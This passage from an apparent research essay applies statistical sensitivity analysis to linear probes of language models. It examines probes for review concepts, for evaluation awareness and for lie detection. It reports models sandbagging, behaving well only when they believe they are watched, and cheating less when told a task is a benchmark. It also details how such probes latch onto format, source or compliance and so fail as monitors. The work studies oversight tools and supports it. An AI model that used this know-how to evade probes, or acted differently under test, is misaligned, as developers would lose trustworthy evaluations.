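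The Amazon reviews help distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some concepts are naturally correlated in language. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas the first person is about equally common in both. Yet at 90% agreement, median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of that difference is an artefact, because negation edits shifted scores slightly the other way even after decorrelated training. This may be because replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the opinion. Relative to decorrelated training, sensitivity rose by 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. The probes therefore learned an association that is absent from ordinary reviews at least as readily as one that is already there.

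Such correlations can occur naturally. In the original biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so training a probe on the unmodified data would come close to the strongest of Klein's three conditions.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* is more reassuring because its probes held steady until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. Klein's 70% agreement is a correlation of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and some restaurant probes already had a sensitivity of 0.54 at that level. The data, models and measures all differ. *From Isolation to Entanglement* measured how closely a probe's score correlates with its own concept, which changes little when the score also responds to a nuisance concept. For example, in decorrelated data, the score T + 0.5N still has a correlation of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89 with T.

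Decorrelated training removed most of the average effect, but single edits to the restaurant reviews still moved the probes' scores. For the median Qwen probe, the average shift was only 0.07 because increases and decreases partly cancelled, while the average size of a shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.25. The model's directions for service and food also had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. A difference-of-means probe for service therefore responds to food even when its training data are balanced, because its sensitivity to food is the cosine multiplied by the length of the food direction and divided by the length of the service direction. Logistic regression can learn weights that respond less to food, and it was much less affected in these reviews.

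### The cost of a better choice

Researchers can reduce the problem without editing texts if they have nuisance labels for the data they use to choose a probe. Klein compared the usual choice, the most accurate probe, with the one that best ranked the texts in which target and nuisance disagree. In those texts, T + αN separates the classes by only 1 − α, so noise disrupts the ranking more as α grows. Kumar and colleagues had proposed a related score, which compares a probe's accuracy on such texts with that of a probe trained without the correlation.

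| Target and nuisance | Model | Most accurate probe | Best on conflicting texts | Best on conflicting texts, nuisance-erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
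| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

These are average sensitivities over three training samples at 90% agreement. The second method lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, and the third by at most 0.007. Food and service were correlated in the test data too, so a probe that ignores the food loses a useful clue, and some of the drop in AUROC reflects this rather than a worse measurement of service. Even with a well-chosen restaurant probe, a remark about the food still shifts the score by a third of the distance between good and bad service, which is a large response.

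The ranking on conflicting texts is useful only alongside overall accuracy, because a score of −N would rank those texts perfectly without measuring the target.

### Nuisance sensitivity and the robustness value

Klein did not calculate robustness values, but they require very little. As Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, readers can work them out from an ordinary regression table. For a probe, the regression would predict the score from the target label. AUROC is enough for an approximation if the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are the same size. An AUROC of 0.966 then puts the class averages 2.58 standard deviations apart. The quantity f is half of that, 1.29, so

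RV = ½(√(1.29⁴ + 4 × 1.29²) − 1.29²) = 0.70

Under these assumptions, the robustness value is accuracy on another scale. An AUROC of 0.956 corresponds to a robustness value of 0.68. The nine equally accurate restaurant probes must therefore have almost the same robustness value, although their sensitivity to food ranges from 0.54 to 0.83. Like accuracy, the robustness value doesn't distinguish probes by their sensitivity to this nuisance.

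A large robustness value can also be misleading. In data with ρ = 0.9, the nuisance and the target have a correlation of 0.8, so the target label explains 0.64 of the variance in a score that consists only of the nuisance. This gives f² = 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 and a robustness value of 0.71, slightly higher than for the real probes.

The extreme-scenario value, which assumes that hidden factors explain all the remaining variance, is a correct warning here. It is 0.64 for the nuisance-only score, exactly the share of the target's variance that the nuisance explains. For the restaurant probes it is 1.29²/(1 + 1.29²) = 0.62, slightly below 0.64. So a hidden concept that agreed with service as often as food did in these data could account for the entire score if it explained at least 94% of the variance that service leaves over. Accuracy alone could not rule that out, but the edits to the service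 did, because they moved the score by about the full gap.

A robustness value concerns the claim that the score responds to the target at all, while nuisance sensitivity concerns the stronger claim that the score responds to little else. A robustness value requires only scores and target labels and covers concepts nobody has thought of, but someone still has to judge how strong such a concept could be. Nuisance sensitivity replaces that judgement with a measurement for a named nuisance concept. This requires labels for the concept, a way to edit it and a check on the edits, and the result sets no limit on any other concept.

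### Concepts that resist editing

Some nuisances can't be edited without changing a text's meaning. Klein also tried a probe for toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges accepted only 13% of the edits that replaced these groups with Christians or straight people, and 29% of the edits in the other direction. For example, swapping the group in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes what the comment claims. Klein reports the results only in an appendix for this reason, but they are troubling. The most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

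Two further language models checked samples of the accepted edits and rated 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, usually because the opinion or its strength had changed. For the restaurant reviews, sensitivity for the Qwen probes near the best AUROC was 0.46 to 0.89 on the 86 accepted edits and 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210, so some probes exceeded the threshold of 1 only when all the edits were used. The ranking of the probes hardly changed.

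All the probes were linear, and the two models have only about 7 and 9 billion parameters. Klein measured one nuisance at a time, so a probe chosen for ignoring gender may still respond to the length of a biography. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct a model's activations from several named features at once to compare the features' contributions. Their list can still omit a feature, including one outside the text that the probe is meant to judge. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), probes for whether a model is being evaluated pointed in different directions when the wording around the same tasks changed, with a cosine similarity of only 0.37.

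## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of the prompt

Developers test language models before release and use the results to predict how the models will behave in real use. That prediction can fail if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model might deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which is called sandbagging, or behave well only when it seems to be under observation. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't show whether it would have noticed on its own, because the question itself suggests a test. Several teams have therefore used probes to look for evaluation awareness, but the test prompts and real prompts in their data also tend to differ in format.

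### Probes that separate tests from real prompts

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe's direction was the difference between the model's average activations in test contexts and in deployment contexts. In one pair of training texts, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the texts differ only in the answer, (A) for yes or (B) for no. The team trained one probe per layer on each of six datasets, which gave 480 probes across the model's 80 layers, and kept the best one from each dataset.

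These six had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829 on test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. The team had chosen the layers using the same prompts, so the figures may be slightly too high. For further experiments, they used the probe that generalised best to other data, which had an AUROC of 0.816. It classified 100%, 94% and 81% of the prompts in three collections of deception tests as tests, but only 37% in a fourth. They took this as a sign that many deception tests already look artificial to models.

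To check for superficial cues, Nguyen and colleagues also classified the prompts by length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.584, and by the number of special characters, which gave 0.598. They concluded that the probe was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 0.816 puts the class averages 1.27 standard deviations apart, and the 0.598 for special characters puts them 0.35 apart. Using special characters as the benchmark, a hidden surface feature would have to separate the classes 3.6 times as well to match the probe.

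That requirement is demanding only if special characters are among the strongest surface features, which seems unlikely. A question followed by four lettered options is much more distinctive than a count of punctuation marks. The team's examples support this, since prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and some real users' maths questions got test-like scores because they resembled benchmark problems.

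### Crossing context with format

In the usual training data for these probes, the tests are benchmark questions in a fixed template and the deployment prompts are messages that people typed to a chatbot. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the two missing combinations of context and format:

- Tests in benchmark format are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, science and arithmetic.
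- Real prompts in free form are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.
- Real prompts in benchmark format are ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Tests in free form are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop a probe from using length, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 of each. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Standard training used only tests in benchmark format and real prompts in free form. Paired training used both tests and real prompts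 in both formats, with a fifth of the prompts held out for testing. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free form | Real prompts, free form | Real prompts, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe labelled nearly every prompt in benchmark format as evaluation and no prompt in free form. Results at the other layers were almost identical. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal academic tone but left them in free form, the probe still flagged almost none of them, so it was responding to the template rather than the tone.

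Klein's nuisance sensitivity is the nuisance's effect divided by the target's. We can approximate it here by using the share of flagged prompts instead of the average score and weighting the four cells equally. Changing the format (the nuisance) moves the share by (98.8 + 94.5)/2 = 96.65 points, and changing the context (the target) moves it by (4.3 + 0)/2 = 2.15 points. The sensitivity is 96.65/2.15, or about 45, compared with 0.89 for Klein's worst restaurant probe on the accepted edits.

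### An E-value of about 700

Suppose a researcher had only the two cells in the standard training data. The probe flags 98.8% of the tests and none of the 1,076 real prompts, so the risk ratio is infinite. To allow for sampling error, we can replace the zero with the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, which is about 3/1,076 = 0.279% at 95% confidence. Devbunova did not calculate an E-value, but the usual formula gives

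risk ratio = 98.8/0.279 = 354

E-value = 354 + √(354 × 353) ≈ 700

For comparison, smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer has an E-value of 9 + √(9 × 8) ≈ 17.5. By this measure, the evidence that the probe detects evaluation is about 40 times as robust to confounding as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

The result is very different if both groups are in benchmark format:

risk ratio = 98.8/94.5 = 1.0455

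E-value = 1.0455 + √(1.0455 × 0.0455) = 1.26

In free form, the probe flags nothing in either context, so there is no association left to explain.

The remainder looks slightly more fragile than it is because risk ratios have a ceiling when outcomes are common. The prompts that did not receive the label make up 5.5% of the real prompts and 1.2% of the tests, a ratio of 4.6 with an E-value of 8.6. The difference is only 4.3 points whether we count the prompts with the label or those without it. Devbunova also held out no benchmark questions when testing the standard probe, so some of those points may come from testing it on its own training examples.

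### Why the large E-value gave no protection

A large E-value is reassuring only if no hidden concept is likely to be that strong. In the standard training data, every test has benchmark format and no real prompt does, so the format is infinitely more common among the tests.

In the bounding factor, ab/(a + b − 1), a therefore has no limit, so the factor approaches b, the number of times that format multiplies the probability of a flag. Among the real prompts, benchmark format raises the flagged share from at most 0.279% to 94.5%, so b is at least 339. Dividing the observed ratio of 354 by 339 leaves 1.05, the same ratio as the direct comparison within benchmark format. The E-value was therefore arithmetically correct. Format had almost all the strength that the E-value required, but the data in the two original cells could not have shown this.

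The robustness value fails in the same way. If we code each prompt as 1 when the probe flags it and 0 otherwise, the label explains 97.6% of the variance in the probe's flags, which gives a robustness value of 0.98. A robustness value is always below 1, so even one this high is less than the 100% of the variance in the label that format explains.

Both failures come from a lack of overlap, since a training prompt's format always predicts its label. Neither a larger sample from the same sources nor closer matching on length would help. In Klein's most correlated training data, target and nuisance still disagreed in one text in ten, which was enough to choose a better probe. The standard data for evaluation awareness contain no such cases, so researchers have to create them. The same applies to any other property that the choice of sources fixes, such as the prompts' authors or topics.

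The claim that standard probes isolate evaluation awareness fails whether the model infers from a multiple-choice layout that it is in a test or represents the layout without drawing any conclusion from it. The standard probe would give the same results in both cases. The inference would be sensible, since few people type out four lettered options when they want help. If the model makes it, the probe misclassifies the origin of the rewritten ShareGPT messages but correctly detects what the model inferred. Devbunova's labels record only a prompt's origin, so they cannot rule this out.

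### Paired training and the source of the prompts

Paired training seems to solve the problem. The error on real prompts in benchmark format fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the sensitivity to format, by the same approximation, fell from 45 to 0.03. Within benchmark format, the risk ratio is now 98.5/7.2 = 13.7, which gives an E-value of 27. Devbunova concludes that the probe learns the underlying concept once format no longer coincides with the label.

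However, every deployment prompt in the experiment came from ShareGPT, and no evaluation prompt did. Source therefore matches the label as completely as format did before, and an E-value of 27 offers no more protection than one of 700. A paired probe could succeed by detecting the subjects that ShareGPT users ask about. In benchmark format, it could also succeed by detecting DeepSeek-V3's writing, because DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the deployment prompts in that format and none of the evaluation prompts. Holding out a fifth of the prompts does not help, because the held-out prompts come from the same sources.

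Small traces of rewriting can affect a probe's results. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added an "Answer:" field or part of a solution to its multiple-choice questions. The standard probe flagged 55 to 70% of the rewrites before Devbunova removed these additions and 94 to 95% afterwards.

The free-form tests are the weakest of the four cells. MuTual tests whether a model can follow a conversation, but Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which doesn't test anything on its own, and describes the result as an approximation. The standard probe's score of 0.0% on these prompts is therefore weak evidence against it, since a perfect detector of evaluation might also score 0.0%. The paired probe's score of 100% is more suspicious. If the text contains little sign of a test, the probe is probably recognising MuTual. These prompts were also shorter than the others, because the length matching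 covered only the two cells used in standard training, so a paired probe could have learned that short, casual prompts are tests.

A check on new sources supports this reading. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of them as evaluation. Researchers wrote these prompts to test models, so a probe that had learned the general concept should have flagged at least some of them. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may not recognise them as tests, or the probes may have learned a narrower concept, such as a test of ability. A better check would take real prompts from a second collection of conversations and tests from benchmarks the probes had never seen, and put each in both formats.

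### Training on matched prompts

Another way to remove format from the training data is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in a statement of the context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 such pairs, in which the model is told it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions did worse.

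The probes can't learn from the training pairs that tests have a particular layout. But the team tested them on real WildChat conversations and questions from the MASK honesty benchmark, so format and source again coincided with the label in the test data. A direction learned from the word "evaluator" may separate the two datasets partly because it overlaps with the model's representation of formal or artificial text. How well the probes separated the datasets also varied a lot between layers, and for the Olmo models it fell below chance at several layers.

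The bounds would rank this evidence in the wrong order. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a robustness value of 0.31, far below the 0.98 for Devbunova's standard probe. But the probes trained on matched pairs are better evidence, because their training data excludes one major rival explanation.

These experiments still support the claim that activations contain decodable information separating tests from real use. The claim is modest because benchmark questions and chat messages are easy to tell apart. It is harder to establish whether the model has concluded that it is being tested, because researchers usually have no record of what it concluded about a given prompt.

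### A model that marks the tests it recognises

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to leave such a record by putting a section sign (§) in its answers whenever it believes it is in an evaluation. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that do this. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. They then told the model that it belonged to this family and gave it prompts from 16 datasets.

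The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests. When the system prompt stated that the model was in an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. When it stated the opposite, the sign almost disappeared from every dataset tested this way. The sign therefore tracks something about evaluation. Without such a statement, the model seems to rely mainly on whether a prompt looks like a test question. This lends some support to the defence of the standard probe, because format is part of how this model recognises a test.

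With the sign as the label, Donnelly and colleagues could test probes within a single dataset. The sign appeared for 14.8% of WildChat prompts, so the source no longer coincided with the label. They built ten probes on the original Qwen model, so that the probes could not simply learn what the sign meant, and used them to predict whether the sign would appear.

| Dataset | Probe from 16 matched pairs | Best trained probe |
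|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

These are AUROCs for activations read just before the model began its reasoning. The probe from matched pairs did no better than guessing on three of the four datasets. The team trained the best probe on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. It did well on WildChat but was close to chance on the two datasets designed for studying evaluation awareness. Two other methods for interpreting activations were also unreliable.

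A hidden concept, the first word of the prompt, also confounds the high scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Every BBH prompt in the experiment began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. When the team read the activations slightly later, at the start of the reasoning, the matched-pair probe's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.427. Keeping the source fixed had removed one concept that coincided with the label, but within BBH the first word still nearly coincided with it.

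These results are evidence against the probes, but they come from one specially trained model. The training may have moved the relevant directions, which would put a probe built on the original model at a disadvantage. The sign may also be an imperfect record, since it rarely appeared in tasks that required tool use, even when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated.

### Whether models act on it

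A direction that predicts poorly can still affect behaviour. When Donnelly and colleagues pushed their model's activations along the matched-pair direction, the share of HarmBench answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing the other way reduced the share on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Heidari and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary models. Their probe scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model mentioned being in a test, but steering four of the models along the probe's direction could make such remarks more common.

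Neither result shows that evaluation awareness changes behaviour that matters for safety. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing that. They instructed their model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore the accuracy by steering. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, about 2 percentage points. Steering with individual features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25% of the loss, but a feature that responded to Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, so the recovery may have little to do with evaluation. Adding a remark about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the loss.

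Anthropic has reported a larger effect from an internal intervention. A post in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of the company's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Suppressing a direction called "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing other evaluation-awareness directions or random ones had much smaller effects. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but its name suggests a contrast between tests and conversations, so it may also carry information about format.

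Newer models often mention unprompted that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. This is direct evidence, without a probe, that the model considers the question. To know whether it can tell tests from real use, we would also need the rate in ordinary conversations, just as Cornfield needed the cancer rate among non-smokers. If that rate were also 96%, the result would show only that the model is generally suspicious. A low rate would be hard to interpret too, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned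 them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

Anthropic also looks for cases where awareness affects a decision. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores whether signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. The objection seems right, since nobody compared the same situations with and without the awareness.

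Changing the prompt allows that comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes an informal experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experimenter decided which prompts had the line and changed nothing else, so no property of the task can confound the comparison, as with the order of names in Lehmann and colleagues' prompts. At least one recent model therefore acts on being told that it is in a test, though the result comes from a single task and peralice calls it very tentative.

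The line may still have conveyed more than one concept, because it mentioned both that this was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested the effects of these two kinds of information separately in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using tasks in which an agent meets a warning or a restriction and must decide how to respond. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for substantially raised or lowered their success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. All six models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what we would expect from models that behave well only when tested. In these tasks, behaviour depended on what the model believed the test was for, which a probe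 trained to separate tests from conversations was not designed to measure.

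## Lie-detection probes and the concepts that accompany truth

Developers would also like to know when a model lies, commonly defined in this field as saying something it believes to be false. Several teams have trained probes to detect lies from a model's activations. But a chatbot's true answers are usually also the ones that it is most likely to give, that comply with its instructions, and that match the beliefs of the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. A probe could learn any of these concepts instead of truth. To separate them, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models play characters who deny well-known facts.

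### Fifteen personas and three tests

The team wrote 15 persona system prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five personas are from the real world, five are from fiction, such as a British wizard, and five are from history, such as a medieval physician. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered all 1,486 questions twice, once in persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. The first author reviewed the questions and answers by hand.

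Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a flat-earther persona lies whenever it denies that the Earth is round.

They read each answer in two ways. In the first, the answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so the probe could tell from the prompt alone whether the answer is true. In the second, the true and false answers both follow the persona's prompt, so the probe has to tell them apart some other way.

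Three further tests put truth in conflict with one other concept at a time:

- For likelihood, the model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the answers so far have been wrong. Another wrong answer is then more likely than a right one.
- For persona belief, the system prompt introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that her reply may agree or disagree with this belief.
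- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in a certain kind of bracket. If it demands square brackets, the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. True answers are the positive class, so an AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. The paper counts eight earlier probes but lists results for nine, presumably because the first two rows are versions of the same probe.

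| What the probe learned to tell apart | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
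| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after a truth or a lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
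| Facts and disobedient answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well with their own prompts. When both answers share a persona, the score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions drops from 0.862 to 0.438. This probe only had to learn to detect the instruction, because nothing else distinguished the two classes in its training data. Every factual statement appeared once after each instruction, and the researchers left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words), where it usually becomes clear whether the statement is true. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt barely changes, from 0.906 to 0.901, because the prompt in its training data didn't indicate whether a reply was true.

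Moving an answer to a prompt that did not produce it might by itself lower a probe's score. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 when the same answers followed the persona's prompt. This mismatch cannot be the main problem, since each setup has one answer that its prompt did not produce.

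Eight of the nine earlier probes score below 0.4 on compliance, mostly far below chance. A probe that scores 0.032 ranks the false but compliant answer above the true one in about 97% of comparisons. The ninth probe scores 0.956, but it gets its answers backwards on the personas' own prompts, so its high score is not evidence that it detects truth.

### Training on answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. In some examples, the user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement. Others use negated statements, such as "this city is not in that country", so that the probe can't rely on the word "not" to detect falsehood.

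In the third kind, which is new, a system prompt orders the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. For another question, the order is always to answer "Yes" and the truth is "No". The true reply is therefore always disobedient. It is also very unlikely, because all three models assign more than 99% of the probability to the obedient one. In the other training examples, truth and compliance go together, as they usually do. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would therefore make many mistakes across the whole mixture.

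The team also changed where the probe reads the activations. The original probe for true and false statements reads them at the last token of the statement, while the new one reads them at the end-of-turn marker, which is the same for every answer. This change alone raised the shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898 but left the compliance score at 0.164. Presenting the statements as chat replies barely changed either score. Adding the disobedient answers then raised the shared-persona score to about 0.976 and the compliance score to 1.000. So most of the gain with personas came from the new reading position, and the disobedient answers removed the probe's reliance on compliance.

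Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate these concepts from truth. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contain no personas. But it is an average, and the probe scored lower on the fictional personas. It scored 0.892 for the British wizard on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt was slightly better overall, at 0.934 compared with 0.900.

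### Rosenbaum's bound for matched pairs

The true and false answers to each question form a matched pair. Paul Rosenbaum published a sensitivity analysis for such pairs in 1987, building on Cornfield's work and adding an allowance for sampling error. Hasegawa and Small (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, illustrate it with a study of 699 Toronto drivers who had been in a collision. The study compared each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with the same ten minutes a week earlier. Of these drivers, 185 were on the phone in only one of the two periods, and for 164 of them it was the ten minutes before the crash.

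If phones had no effect and the periods were otherwise alike, each of these calls would be equally likely to fall in either period. A sign test calculates how probable it would then be to get at least 164 out of 185 by chance. Rosenbaum lets a hidden factor tilt the odds within each pair, but by no more than a factor of Γ (gamma). At worst, the probability of the predicted result in any pair rises from one half to

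Γ / (1 + Γ)

The researcher reruns the sign test with this probability and raises Γ until the result stops being significant. For the drivers, that happens at 5.53. A stressful day, for example, would have to make the odds of a call before the crash more than five times the odds a week earlier. In a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer, Rosenbaum found a limit of about 6.

A probe is predicted to give the true answer the higher score. Suppose it does so in 75 of 100 pairs. With no hidden concept, Γ is 1 and each pair is a coin toss, so the probability of 75 or more successes is less than one in a million. With Γ = 2, the probability that the true answer scores higher in each pair is 2/3, and the probability of 75 or more successes is 4.6%. With Γ = 2.1, it is about 7%. The finding is therefore significant at the 5% level as long as no hidden concept more than doubles the odds that the higher-scoring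 answer is the true one.

Von Klinski and colleagues did not calculate Γ, but they measured one concept, likelihood, that we can use for comparison. In their original data, where each answer follows its own prompt, the true answer was the more likely one in 83.1% of pairs on average, which gives odds of 83.1/16.9, or 4.9. A probe that responded only to likelihood would rank 83.1% of pairs correctly, so ranking 75 out of 100 pairs correctly would be no evidence that a probe detects truth. A probe would need to rank at least 90 out of 100 correctly for the result to be significant at a Γ of 4.9.

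### Pairs written to instruction

Γ is a useful measure if a hidden concept favours the true answer in some pairs and the false one in others, as likelihood does. This usually happens when nobody decides how the members of a pair should differ. For example, a driver's stressful day sometimes falls on the day of the crash and sometimes a week before it. For lies, researchers could collect natural pairs from a model that sometimes answers the same question truthfully and sometimes falsely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a promising source, models with built-in censorship, which answer untruthfully without being told to lie. In that paper, probes detected the untruthful answers effectively and with little compute.

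When researchers instruct a model to lie, the instruction differs in the same direction in every pair of true and false answers. Suppose the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions ranked 86.2% of the 1,486 pairs correctly. (We borrow the figure from its AUROC, which compares all the true and false answers for a persona, not only those to the same question.) This result would stay significant up to a Γ of about 5.5, so likelihood, with a Γ of 4.9, could not explain it. But every false answer followed a persona's system prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's, so the odds for the system prompt are 1,486 to 0 and its Γ is infinite. When both answers followed the same prompt, the probe's score fell below chance.

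As with format in the evaluation-awareness data, more results of the same kind cannot help. Even a perfect 100 out of 100 pairs is significant only up to a Γ of about 33. The shared persona removes the difference in prompts, but the true answer now always contradicts the persona. This new difference works against the probe, so a high score is convincing, but a low score does not show which concept the probe tracked.

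Statisticians have relaxed the bound for cases where a hidden concept decides only some of the pairs. Hasegawa and Small prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, Γ can limit the average pair instead of the worst one. If the concept decides 20 of 100 pairs and leaves the other 80 to chance, the average probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.5. A result of 75 out of 100 would survive a bias of that size. If the concept decides 40 pairs, the average probability is 0.7, Γ is 2.3, and the result would not survive. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) similarly limits the bias in most pairs and leaves it unlimited in the rest. Neither method helps when the concept decides all the pairs.

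### A probe that passed all three tests

If Γ has no upper limit, a developer may fall back on benchmarking against known concepts. The Gemma 4 results show that this can fail badly. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the answers with their own prompts, 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 with a shared persona.

Before that last result, a developer could have argued that three plausible rival concepts had almost no effect on the probe, and that a hidden concept would have to be far stronger than any of them to matter. That result then revealed one that strong. If a measured concept's strength is close to zero, any reasonable multiple of it is also close to zero. The better a probe does on the known tests, the less useful those tests are for estimating how strong an unknown concept might be.

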